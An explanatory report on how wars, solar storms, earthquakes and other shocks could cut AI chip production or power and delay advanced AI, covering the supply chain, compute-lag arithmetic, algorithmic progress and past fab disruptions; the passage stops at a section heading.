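# Could war, solar storms and similar shocks halt compute growth and delay advanced AI?

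## Where AI's computing power comes from

Developers use compute, or computing power, to train artificial intelligence (AI) models, run them for users and experiment with new ones. Engineers measure it in arithmetic operations, each a single addition or multiplication. Nearly all of it comes from AI chips, processors that carry out huge numbers of these operations in parallel. A few factories make the chips, using equipment and materials from suppliers in the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and elsewhere. The finished chips run in data centres that can draw as much electricity as a small city.

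A war, an extreme solar storm or another large disruption could interrupt this supply or the power it needs. "Delay" here means how much later advanced AI would arrive than in the same world without the shock. Advanced AI means AI able to do most intellectual work, including AI research, at least as well as human experts. Most such shocks would slow AI as a side effect, but a state at war might also attack chip factories or data centres to hold back a rival. Regulation and agreed pauses could slow AI too, but they are a separate subject. In 2012, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon listed disasters among the possible "speed bumps" on the way to machine intelligence. AI has since come to depend on particular factories and power grids, so it is now possible to work through what a given disaster would do.

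### How fast compute is growing

Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks the inputs to AI, reports in *AI scaling* that models have consistently performed better as developers trained them with more compute, power and data. Compute also limits what a company can do with a model after training, because every answer takes computation, and how many experiments researchers can run. Where a breakdown of a leading AI company's spending exists, between 54% and 62% of the money goes on chips and computing time, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. Better methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability over time, and this algorithmic progress could continue even if chip deliveries stopped.

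Computing power has grown fastest in the largest training runs. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the compute used to train frontier language models, the most capable of their time, has grown fivefold per year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The largest known run trained Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, and Epoch AI estimates that it took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Data on closed models have been scarce since early 2025, and newer runs have probably passed that figure.

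Chip production has grown more slowly. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has since grown about 2.5-fold a year, doubling every nine months. Growth may be slowing further, but Epoch AI does not find the slowdown statistically significant, and a lull between two generations of chips from Nvidia, the largest designer, could explain it.

Training runs could outgrow chip production partly because developers trained for longer and used more chips for each run. The leading developers have also taken a rising share of the world's chips, which cannot continue indefinitely. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the AI compute in operation, and that the five developers with the most compute together probably used less than half. OpenAI's compute was growing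 about fourfold a year while the world's grew threefold. If the top two developers started with a combined share of 20% and kept outgrowing the world total at that rate, they would hold around 80% within five years. After that, their compute could grow little faster than the world's supply of chips. The longer the trend lasts, the more directly a loss of chip production would limit the leading developers.

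The compute stock is all the AI chips installed and working at a given time, while compute production is the new computing power made and installed per year. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* adds up different chips by converting them into equivalents of Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. A Google chip that can do 2.3 times as many operations per second counts as 2.3 H100s. On this measure, the industry had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Perhaps 12 to 16 million of them were running, since installation takes time. The stock tripled during 2025, so about two-thirds of it was less than a year old. If sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year through 2026, the total sold would be near 50 million by the end of that year.

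### From lithography machine to data centre

Nvidia, an American chip designer, accounted for about half of the AI chips sold by late 2025 and two-thirds of their combined computing power. Google, Amazon, AMD and China's Huawei design most of the rest. Apart from Huawei, nearly all of these companies depend on the same manufacturer.

That manufacturer needs wafers, thin discs of very pure silicon, and machines to print circuits on them. The two largest wafer makers, Shin-Etsu Chemical and Sumco, are Japanese. Chip factories print the finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which projects the circuit onto the wafer using light of very short wavelength. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes EUV machines, and one can weigh 165 tons. Customers keep raising their forecasts of how many machines they will need, according to Gore-Langton's *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand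 outpaces expansion plans* (2026). ASML expects its supply to fall short of demand in 2027 and 2028, according to Euronews' *ASML posts record sales and warns it can’t keep up with AI* (2026).

The factory, or fab, builds the circuits layer by layer and then cuts the wafer into separate dies. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company, controls about 90% of the world's advanced fabrication. TSMC makes nearly all leading-edge AI chips, mostly in Taiwan, and is also building fabs in Arizona, Japan and Germany. Huawei's chips come from a separate manufacturing chain, which supplied roughly 6% of AI chips in 2025.

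AI chips took only about 12% of advanced wafers in 2025, so their designers could get more by outbidding phone and computer makers, but this room to expand is shrinking. The main AI chips are now moving to TSMC's 3-nanometre process. In *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) expected AI to take just under 60% of that process's output in 2026 and 86% in 2027.

An AI processor needs memory that can supply data fast enough for it to work at full speed. High-bandwidth memory does this with stacked memory chips. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make most of it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) reports that memory made up about two-thirds of the component cost of an AI chip by the end of 2025.

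The memory then goes to TSMC for advanced packaging, which sets it beside the processor on a thin layer of silicon full of short, dense wiring. TSMC does most of this work, though it has passed some to ASE and Amkor, and Intel offers a rival method. The fab makes the dies roughly 16 weeks before a finished chip ships, and packaging takes place about 8 weeks before. If the fabs stopped but the packaging lines and memory factories kept working, finished chips would therefore keep arriving for up to about four months.

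Taiwanese companies also dominate the assembly of packaged chips into servers. Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron make most AI servers, Tom's Hardware reports, but they are expanding in the United States and Mexico. The United States imported $159 billion of data-centre equipment from Taiwan and $142 billion from Mexico in 2025, according to *America’s AI Boom Has a Trade Policy Blind Spot* by the Coalition for Prosperous America, an advocacy group. Server assembly looks easier to move than chipmaking. But Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform relies on 150 supply partners in Taiwan, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*, and a single missing part can hold up a server.

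The supply chain ends at data centres, which need electricity to run the chips. One AI chip draws around 1,000 watts, and cooling and other equipment roughly double a site's total draw. By late 2025 the world's AI data centres had a power capacity of tens of gigawatts, comparable to the peak demand of New York State. Most of them are far from the fabs. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports from customs records that, since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The largest known site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, has computing capacity equivalent to 1.5 million H100 chips.

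The time needed to add capacity differs a good deal along the chain.

| Link | Adding capacity | Source |
|---|---|---|
| ASML's lithography machines | Planned rise of 30% in 2027, with a possible further 30% in 2028 | Gore-Langton |
| TSMC's leading-edge fabs | New cleanrooms have to come first; too little new capacity to meet demand for two years from March 2026 | Chiam and colleagues |
| High-bandwidth memory | All three makers effectively sold out; shortage likely through 2027 | Epoch AI |
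| TSMC's advanced packaging | From 35,000–40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to 65,000–75,000 a year later | Epoch AI |
| Gigawatt-scale data centre | About two years to build | Epoch AI |

Packaging has been the easiest step to expand, so the main bottleneck has moved from packaging in late 2024 to memory in 2025 and then towards the fabs. ASML's growth of 30% a year is much slower than that of compute production, which grows 2.5-fold a year. Much of the gap has been covered by chips that do more computing per wafer with each generation and by AI taking wafers from other products. These figures all describe companies expanding what they already know how to do in peacetime. Replacing TSMC's Taiwanese fabs after losing them would be far harder.

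### What a shock can hit

The fabs are mostly in East Asia and the data centres mostly in the United States, so a single disaster may hit one and spare the other. A war around Taiwan could stop the supply of new chips but leave most installed chips running. A long blackout in North America could idle a large share of installed chips while the fabs kept producing new ones.

When chip production stops, companies can still train models and serve users with the chips they have. AI hardware generally lasts several years, although the exact number is disputed. But the companies' computing power stops growing, which is a large loss in an industry where most of the chips are less than a year old. They also lose access to better chips. Epoch AI found that developers published the last frontier model trained on a leading chip design a median of 3.9 years after the chip's release, so companies would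 eventually be using hardware they would otherwise have replaced.

Destroying installed chips cuts compute at once, but the lost chips are easier to replace if the factories survive. Suppose a disaster at the end of 2025 had destroyed half of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by then. With sales at about 4 million a quarter and growing as usual, new chips would have replaced them in roughly half a year. Rebuilding the data centres could take longer, and might well determine how soon compute recovers. A disaster would also have to cover a very wide area to do so much damage. Colossus 2 holds only about 3% of the 50 million H100-equivalents that the extrapolation above gives for the end of 2026.

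A power cut idles chips but usually doesn't damage them, so they can run again when the power returns. High electricity prices matter much less than losing power. Power for an H100 costs about $1,000 a year and renting the chip out brings in more than $15,000, according to Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026), so the owner of a working data centre has good reason to keep it running. Higher prices may still deter investors from building new data centres, since a 10% to 20% rise in total costs could be enough to stop some projects. Fabs are in a similar position to working data centres. TSMC used around 8% of Taiwan's electricity in 2024 and spent less than 3% of its revenue on it, so it could pay far higher prices but could not easily do without the supply.

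The contribution of people is harder to quantify. Fabs need engineers and data centres need technicians. If researchers leave for military work or cannot reach their laboratories, the chips can still serve existing models to customers, but fewer people are left to design experiments to run on those chips.

How long a shock matters depends on whether it halts compute growth, slows it or sets it back temporarily. In a halt, no new chips arrive, and the stock stays flat and then shrinks as chips fail. In a slowdown, chips arrive more slowly than they otherwise would have, but the stock can still grow considerably. If production had stayed at its late-2025 level of about 4 million H100-equivalents a quarter, the total sold would still have risen by 80% in 2026, 44% in 2027 and 31% in 2028, compared with a tripling in 2025. In a temporary setback, compute falls or goes idle for a while, then growth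 resumes at about its old rate, but months or years behind the earlier schedule. Even a long halt in chip production would not by itself stop AI research. Epoch AI points out that companies can still do research and train new models with a fixed amount of compute.

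## How lost chip production turns into delay

The setback to the compute stock from a chip shortage can be calculated with simple arithmetic. The resulting delay to AI progress is harder to estimate, because researchers disagree about how closely progress follows compute.

### From missing chips to a lag in compute

Suppose the world has 100 units of AI compute and the stock doubles every year. This requires factories to add chips at a rate of about 69 units a year now and twice that a year later. If a disaster now cuts production to 20% of its current rate, or about 14 units a year, for two years, the stock will reach about 128 units by the end of that period. Without the disaster, it would have reached 400.

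The world now has less than a third of the compute it would have had without the disaster. The delay is how much later the stock reaches a given size than it would have otherwise. Undisturbed growth would have brought the stock to 128 units in about four months. With the disaster it took 24 months, so compute is about 20 months, or 1.65 years, behind.

More generally, if production falls to a fraction f of its earlier rate for D years, and the stock had been growing at a continuous rate g, compute ends up D − ln(1 + fgD)/g years behind, where ln is the natural logarithm. For a stock that doubles yearly, g is 0.69. In a complete halt, f is zero and the lag equals the length of the halt. If production stays at its old rate for two years, a stock that had been doubling yearly ends up about nine months behind. The stock's earlier growth rate has little effect on the lag. If production runs at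 20% of its earlier rate for two years, the lag is 1.65 years for a stock that had been doubling yearly and 1.66 years for one that had been growing 2.5-fold a year, which is close to the recent growth of chip sales.

The lag can still change after the shock. If the stock immediately resumes doubling every year, compute stays 1.65 years behind permanently. This is optimistic, since factories would have to restart at about 89 units a year, well above the 69 they made before the disaster. If they restart at 69 and production then doubles yearly, the lag rises towards two years, because the industry has lost two years of expansion. If growth stays slower than before, the lag keeps increasing until growth recovers.

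| Compute needed | Years late if the stock doubles yearly again | Years late if production restarts at its old rate, then doubles yearly | Years late if the stock grows only 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 units | 1.65 | 1.78 | 2.11 |
| 400 units | 1.65 | 1.90 | 2.82 |
| 1,600 units | 1.65 | 1.97 | 4.23 |

The lag can also shrink. If the disaster left the factories intact and their owners kept expanding them, production might return straight to the 277 units a year it would have reached anyway. Compute would then be about seven months behind after one year and three months behind after two. A blockade or a power cut might allow such a recovery, but destroying the main factories would not. Prices may also stay high after factories reopen, as hard drive prices did after the 2011 floods in Thailand, and the same budget would then buy fewer chips.

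### Wear, failure and reallocation

Chips also fail, and a shortage leaves fewer new ones to replace them. If 10% fail each year, a round figure for illustration, factories must make about 80 units a year before the disaster for the stock to double. During the disaster they make only 16 units a year, so the stock reaches 110 units after two years and compute is 1.9 years behind. If production stops altogether for the two years, the stock falls to 81 units and compute is 2.3 years behind, which is longer than the halt.

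This probably overstates the losses in a short halt, because most AI chips are young. If every chip lasted exactly five years, only about a tenth of a stock that had been doubling yearly would reach that age within the first two years of a halt. Half would reach it during the fifth year, so the largest losses in a long halt would come late. Companies also retire working chips because newer ones do more with the same power, and in a shortage they would keep the old ones. Electricity costs so little compared with what a chip earns that rental prices could fall a long way before switching one off made sense. Repairs would be harder, because replacement memory and network parts come from the same strained suppliers. Technicians could take parts from broken servers, but that would leave a smaller stock of chips.

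AI companies could offset some of these losses in several ways by getting more research out of the chips that remain. If compute doubles yearly, doubling the compute available for research gives a one-time gain equal to a year of growth. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) studies a pause in AI development using a scenario in which a leading company uses half its compute to make models more capable, 5% for safety research and the rest to serve customers. Moving all the compute that serves customers to capability research would increase the compute for that research 1.9-fold, equivalent to 11 months of growth. It would also end the revenue that pays for new chips, so a company would probably not do it without government support.

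A government could also hand one company its rivals' chips. In *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?*, a forum essay with a small simulation, a hypothetical invasion of Taiwan cuts the flow of new chips to American AI companies by a factor of 12 to 18. The US government responds by pooling the rivals' compute under the leading company, which then has 2.5 times as much as before. At the peacetime growth rate the simulation assumes, an increase of that size would take about nine months. The scenario is fictional, but the size of the gain is believable, since even OpenAI used only a small part of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

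Companies could also get more compute out of the chips they already have. Constantin's 2023 essay *The Transistor Cliff* describes the compute in a training run as the product of the run's duration, the number of chips, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieve in practice. Constantin put that share at 30% to 75% at best, which left some room for improvement. A company without new chips could also train for longer.

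Factories that survive could make more AI chips and fewer phone chips. In 2025, AI took about 12% of advanced wafers, so output could have fallen by 80% and still left enough wafers for every AI chip, if buyers had given AI priority and packaging and memory supplies had remained sufficient. This spare capacity is disappearing as AI's share grows. If AI takes 86% of TSMC's 3-nanometre output in 2027, as Chiam and colleagues expected, an 80% fall would leave AI with at most 23% of its earlier supply on that process.

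### Better methods as a substitute for chips

Algorithmic progress can also shorten the delay. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of the pace. In all three, the compute needed for a given result halves every six to eight months, which is roughly a three- to fourfold improvement each year.

Suppose methods improve threefold a year whatever happens to chip production. If the compute stock doubles each year, effective compute, meaning compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, grows sixfold a year. A stock of 128 units instead of 400 is a 3.1-fold shortfall, which growth at that rate makes up in under eight months. The delay to AI would be less than half the 1.65-year lag in compute. Better methods shorten the delay by making effective compute grow faster, but they don't reduce the 3.1-fold shortfall, because the undisturbed world would have them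 too.

Progress in methods may be faster still. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks at the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached each level of capability with the least training compute, and finds that the compute needed fell 16- to 60-fold a year. At those rates, the same shortfall would cause a delay of only three to four months. But this is the pace at which later developers reduce the compute needed to match a capability another developer has already reached. A delay to advanced AI concerns reaching a capability for the first time, which is harder.

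The larger doubt is whether methods would keep improving at the same pace without new chips. Researchers find better methods largely by running experiments, which use compute. Some methods also bring large gains only in large training runs. Davidson's *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives the invented example of a model design that saves about 10% in a run of 10²⁰ operations but makes a run of 10²⁵ operations four times as efficient. If compute stopped growing at the smaller size, developers would never get the larger gain. Davidson thinks this effect hardly inflates the rates of progress that companies measure internally, since they probably measure every few months. It may matter more for public estimates that compare models years apart. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of the measured gain in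 efficiency could come from scaling up a handful of such methods.

Epoch AI also suggests that most of what people call algorithmic progress may come from better data. Patel and Han (2026) tested this in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* by pairing public training recipes from each year from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from each of those years. Newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and newer recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. Gathering and filtering text does not require ever larger training runs, so this source of progress might suffer relatively little from a chip shortage. However, the largest models tested used 10¹⁹ operations, about 50 million times fewer than Grok 4, and the balance between data and recipes could differ at full scale.

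### A model in which progress follows compute

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes that progress depends on experiments as strongly as possible. It measures progress by time horizon, a metric from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. An AI agent with a one-hour time horizon succeeds half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person an hour. From 2019 to 2025, the longest time horizon doubled about every seven months, and the compute OpenAI used for training and experiments also grew exponentially.

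In their model, time horizon Y depends on training compute C multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, A:

Y = F(A × C)

Algorithms improve through experiments, according to an equation that economists use for the production of new ideas:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here dA/dt is the speed at which algorithms improve and E is the compute that researchers spend on experiments. The exponent λ sets how much extra experimental compute speeds up progress, and β sets how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms get better. Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of algorithms is proportional to E^λ/A^β. If E keeps growing at a steady rate, this ratio settles at a constant value. A^β then grows as fast as E^λ, so the growth rate of algorithms is λ/β times the growth rate of experimental compute.

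So compute drives time horizon by two routes, through larger training runs and through more experiments. If training and experiments keep constant shares of the total, the two routes combine into one result:

growth of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

The factor γ is the percentage by which time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and algorithms stay the same. Time horizon and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, so within the model γ must have been constant over those years. If it remains constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of time horizon.

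Whitfill and colleagues tested whether γ is constant using two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the developers used much the same methods but very different amounts of compute, so algorithms stay nearly fixed while C varies. If γ is constant, each family's points should lie on a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, and the two lines should have the same slope. The points, which cover about four orders of magnitude of compute, come very close to this pattern. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within the families, and 95% after correcting for models with an inefficient balance of size and training data.

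This evidence is fairly thin, and Whitfill and colleagues do not consider the test decisive. They estimated most of the time horizons from other benchmarks and measured those of the Llama models less carefully than METR usually does. The line also bends slightly at the top, which would mean that extra compute brings diminishing returns.

They then applied the model to OpenAI's forecast of its spending, in which compute grows at about its historical pace until 2028 and more slowly after that. AI agents would reach one-month tasks at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 on the simple trend. At 80% reliability, the same milestone comes seven years later than the trend. Harder milestones are delayed more, as in the last column of the table above, because more of the progress toward them falls in the slow period. If the bend in the line is real, the delays get longer, and one-week tasks at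 50% reliability would arrive seven years late instead of two.

These projections concern a lasting slowdown. A sudden halt works differently at first, because the proportional result describes a steady state and it takes time to reach a new one. As an example, assume that λ is one half, that λ/β is 0.95, a figure for OpenAI that Whitfill and colleagues use elsewhere in the paper, and that algorithms initially improve 3.5-fold a year, as they estimate. If compute stopped growing overnight, algorithms would still improve about fivefold in two years, compared with twelvefold if compute had kept growing. AI would then be where it would otherwise have been after seven or eight months, so it would be 1.4 years behind rather than two. Once compute grew again, the lag would rise towards two years, because the large experiments that matter most by then would all come two years late.

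These dates are already outdated. *METR Time Horizons* reports that time horizons have doubled about every 3.5 months since 2024, or roughly tenfold a year. Growth in the compute used for frontier training runs has not sped up to match. Either a given increase in compute now produces more progress than it did, or something else is driving it.

### Could software speed up without more chips?

Whitfill and colleagues say they exclude the possibility that AI improves AI software, and so can improve it faster still, on a fixed stock of chips. People in the field call this a software-only singularity or intelligence explosion. If this happened, a chip shortage would delay advanced AI much less. In their main model, only experimental compute limits research, so AI systems that do the work of researchers cannot speed it up. They also tested a version in which human researchers matter too, and the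 result changed little. Halving compute growth would then cut the growth of time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. That version also leaves out AI that improves AI software.

A sign that it might be starting appeared in November 2026. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gave a record of OpenAI's pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) used these figures for 13 models and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

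If compute had been growing steadily, more compute alone could hardly have made loss fall seven times as fast. Under OpenAI's 2020 scaling law, as Constantin describes it, ten times the compute lowers loss by about 11%. For that speedup, a company whose training compute had been growing fivefold a year would have to increase it nearly 80,000-fold a year.

But OpenAI's compute for pretraining may not have been growing steadily. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem around March 2026 and released two years of accumulated research at once. On this account, OpenAI caught up by using chips it already had for much larger runs. The record fits this rather well. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that pretraining loss barely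 changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. If gw is right, the steep fall partly reflects OpenAI finally using its compute, so it is weak evidence that compute has stopped mattering.

Loss is also an incomplete measure. Kaplan (2026), who published Anthropic's loss curve in reply in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Much of the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came from such later training. Mowshowitz also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts it, but the curve is based on a small sample of text.

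Interpretations of broader measures of progress differ in a similar way. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes from a METR investigation at Anthropic that AI has probably doubled the speed of the company's progress. nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, objects that OpenAI's models had a similar twofold speed-up in 2024, before coding agents were good enough to explain it. Large-scale reinforcement learning could have caused both speed-ups, with Anthropic's coming later, in late 2025. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that the 2024 acceleration came when developers were using more reinforcement learning and letting models compute for longer before answering, both of which take a lot of compute. One of its four measures, a test in which models had only five attempts and no outside tools, showed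 no acceleration.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) comes closer to testing the assumption, because it measures how much research a model gets out of a fixed amount of compute. In this benchmark, a model proposes experiments and interprets the results, while a separate coding agent, the same one every time, runs the experiments. Each attempt has 40 hours on a single H100. The eight tasks include choosing training data and fine-tuning models. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same limits, and the best human attempt on each task served as the standard for comparison.

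The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, reached the same result as the experts with 2.3 times less compute (confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). This advantage had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. If the trend carried over to the leading companies, six months of it would make every chip they use for experiments four times as productive. That is more than the 3.1-fold shortfall in the worked example.

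It is far from certain that this carries over. The quality of the final results, regardless of how much compute the models used, doubled only every 14.6 months and showed no acceleration. Jaffe and Sherburn labelled 540 of the models' solutions and found none with a truly new component, but they found none among the human solutions either. When they hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, which is closer to real research, the two models they tested lost about half their efficiency or more, though with so few tasks the drop could be chance. The benchmark also measures time saved on one chip, whereas a company with a hundred thousand chips has to decide what to run on all of them at once and may learn less from each round.

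Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into two existing models of AI progress. In one, the share of simulations in which better choice of experiments is enough to make progress self-sustaining rose from 51% to 88%. In the other, progress became self-sustaining for most of the plausible range, provided AI directed all the research. If a third of research spending still went to people, progress was self-sustaining only in the upper half of the range, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30% of spending.

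AI also saves researchers' time. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had to make a training script run faster. Those using Claude Fable 5 got as far in 4.4 hours as others did in eight hours with Claude Opus 4.6. But saving researchers' time shortens the delay from a chip shortage only if their time, rather than the supply of chips for experiments, is limiting progress.

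The assumption that only experimental compute limits research looks less safe than it did in 2025. But all this evidence comes from a period when the compute stock was growing very fast, and nobody has yet seen how a leading AI company would progress if its compute stopped growing. An estimate of delay that treats progress in methods as fully dependent on compute is therefore best read as the upper end of a range.

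### When the installed chips are already enough

Gan's scenario shows how much could depend on the timing. It starts when AI can automate the engineering side of AI research and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan models the speed of progress as the productivity of research at the current level of AI, multiplied by the square root of research compute. The square root means a research elasticity of one half, so quadrupling compute only doubles the speed. Gan assumes this elasticity for illustration rather than estimating it.

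The elasticity plays much the same role as λ in Whitfill and colleagues' equation. Under a square-root relation, research with 128 units of compute instead of 400 would run at 57% of its undisturbed speed, compared with 32% under a proportional relation. Once AI does most of the research, a square root may understate the slowdown from a shortage, because the chips then have to run the AI researchers as well as the experiments. The forum essay on Taiwan therefore repeats its simulation with a proportional relation.

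Gan's model differs from that of Whitfill and colleagues mainly in what happens as AI improves. In Whitfill and colleagues' equation, new ideas get harder to find, so progress fades when compute stops growing. In Gan's scenario, better AI makes research ten times as productive at the end as at the start, so progress can speed up on a fixed stock of chips. The scenario takes 18 months if compute keeps doubling every six months. If compute stopped growing on the first day, it would take about 32 months by Gan's equations, a delay of 14 months. If compute stopped growing once AI had come halfway, after about 15 months, the delay would be roughly a week.

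A shock to chip production causes little delay once the installed stock of chips is large enough for advanced AI. In the worked example, if advanced AI needs 100 units or fewer, developers already have the chips, and two years of crippled factories cause no delay. Above 100 units, the delay rises steeply when compute alone decides the date. A requirement of 110 units means a delay of seven months, and one of 128 units means the full 1.65 years.

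Better methods shorten the delay because they reduce the compute that advanced AI requires, even when the stock of chips isn't growing. Suppose advanced AI would take 1,000 units of compute with today's methods, and methods improve threefold a year even without new chips. A stock frozen at 100 units would be enough after 2.1 years, while one that started at 100 and doubled every year would be enough after 1.3 years. Even a permanent halt would then delay advanced AI by only about ten months. If advanced AI required 10,000 units with today's methods, the delay would be about 19 months.

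No one knows how much compute advanced AI will need, so we can't be certain which side of the threshold the world is on. Forecasts that rely on a single hardware limit have a poor record. In 2023 Constantin wrote that a world in which slow growth in memory speed held back training "looks like getting GPT-5 in 2040", but OpenAI had released GPT-5.2 by December 2025.

Even past the threshold, a chip shortage could limit how widely people use advanced AI, because each running copy also needs chips. And a company past the threshold is protected only against the loss of new chips. If a disaster destroys or shuts down its installed chips, a company that had enough compute to finish the work has to stop until it can replace or restart them.

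## What past disruptions did to chip and computer supply

No peacetime accident or natural disaster has come close to cutting the world's chip production by 80% for two years, as the disaster in the worked example above did. Most recorded disruptions stopped one factory or cluster of factories for days or weeks. The worst for computer hardware, the 2011 floods in Thailand, cut the world's hard-drive shipments by about 30% for one quarter, and drive prices took about two years to come back down.

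### Fires and power cuts

On 4 July 1993 an explosion wrecked a Sumitomo Chemical plant in Niihama, Japan. The plant made 50% to 60% of the world's supply of an epoxy resin used in the plastic housings of chips. Sumitomo had about a month's stock, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Explosion Destroys Tokyo Semiconductor-Material Factory* (1993), and early estimates put the restart at least six months away. Within days, distributors were asking $65 to $72 for a memory module that had cost $33. The trade publication Tech Monitor called the price rise panic, since rival resin makers were running well below capacity and the large computer makers had plenty of chips in stock. Small firms that bought from week to week paid the higher prices.

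The resin shortage never came. *Slowing Moore's Law*, a pseudonymous essay by Gwern that collects several of these cases, quotes the analyst Jim Handy, who recalled that the industry found plenty of alternative resins within a week. Sumitomo restarted production after about four months. Memory chips stayed scarce until the end of 1995, but Handy attributes that to a shortage that was already developing before the explosion and that the panic made worse.

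A power cut can make a fab lose far more output than it would have produced during the cut. A wafer spends months passing through hundreds of steps, and if the machines stop in the middle of one, the wafers inside may be ruined. On 8 December 2010, a voltage dip interrupted power at Toshiba's flash-memory plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, for about 0.07 seconds. The plant was fully running again in two days, but the accident reduced its output by a fifth over the following months and the world's flash output by 7.5%. Even if the reduction lasted only two months, Toshiba lost the equivalent of about 12 days of production.

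In June 2019, the flash memory plant at Yokkaichi lost power for 13 minutes. The outage hit five fabs, according to SemiMedia. Gwern cites an estimate that it cut the world's flash output that quarter by about 16%. The plant took roughly a month to recover, but flash makers had large unsold stocks, which reduced the effect on supply.

### Earthquakes

The earthquake of 21 September 1999 killed more than 2,400 people in Taiwan and cut power to the Hsinchu science park, which had 28 fabs. The main systems in TSMC's six fabs there were intact, so the delay was mostly due to the power cut. TSMC received a quarter of its usual power on the third day and all of it on the fifth, according to Semiconductor Digest. Its wafer output was 20% of normal on the fifth day and 90% on the eighth. The neighbouring chipmaker UMC had 90% of its machines working again after six days, according to its *Return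 to Production for 90% of Fab Equipment* (1999). Merrill Lynch estimated that Taiwan's chipmakers would lose one and a half to two weeks of production, according to Computerworld's *Taiwan quake endangers chip supply*.

Outsiders expected much worse, and one American newspaper predicted a six-month recovery. More than two weeks after the earthquake, people in the industry still disagreed about Taiwan's output. Moore (1999), in *Chip woes worse?*, quoted a consultant who put it at 50% of capacity and the head of the American industry association, who put it at 75% or more. The companies had an interest in reassuring customers, but prices support the more optimistic view. Tech Monitor reported that the spot price of a memory chip passed $20 two days after the earthquake and soon fell to $10. Analysts it interviewed put the temporary shortfall for a typical computer or phone maker at 5% to 10%.

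TSMC has recovered faster from more recent earthquakes. After a magnitude 7.2 earthquake in April 2024, Taiwan's strongest in 25 years, more than 70% of its machines were running within ten hours and all its fabs within three days, according to TrendForce's *TSMC to Recognize NTD 3 Billion Earthquake Loss* (2024). Reuters' *TSMC estimates losses of $92.4 million due to Taiwan earthquake* (2024) reported a loss of about $92 million, which reduced one quarter's gross margin by half a percentage point.

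A weaker earthquake in January 2025 cost TSMC more, NT$5.3 billion against NT$3 billion, because it shook the southern fabs that make 3- and 5-nanometre chips (Taipei Times, 2025). TSMC had to scrap wafers, but the loss was under 1% of the quarter's revenue, and the company left its forecast for the year unchanged (TSMC, 2025). In July 2026 a magnitude 7.1 earthquake struck Kumamoto in Japan, where TSMC also has a fab. Companies across the local electronics cluster stopped work, mostly for inspections (Yu, 2026), and TSMC's fab was back to normal within a week (Focus Taiwan, 2026).

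Some plants took months to recover. After an earthquake struck Kumamoto in 2016, Sony expected its image sensor plant there to return to full production within a week. A stronger earthquake followed, and full recovery took three and a half months, according to SEMI, the chip-equipment industry's association.

The magnitude 9 earthquake and tsunami that hit Japan in March 2011 did the most damage to chipmaking. They stopped a Shin-Etsu plant that made about a fifth of the world's silicon wafers, though production there recovered by the summer. They also badly damaged the Naka plant of Renesas, a leading supplier of the small processors that control car engines and brakes. Carmakers and other companies sent up to 2,500 people a day to help repair it. Naka began making chips again in June, and supply returned to its old level at the end of September, more than six months after the earthquake.

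No earthquake in Taiwan has yet destroyed a leading-edge fab. In 1999 most of the industry was far enough from the epicentre to escape serious damage, and the 2024 earthquake struck off the opposite coast from the main fabs. The quick recoveries are good evidence of how fabs cope with strong shaking from a distant earthquake, but weaker evidence of how they would cope with one directly beneath Hsinchu or Tainan.

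### Gwern's argument and the Thai floods

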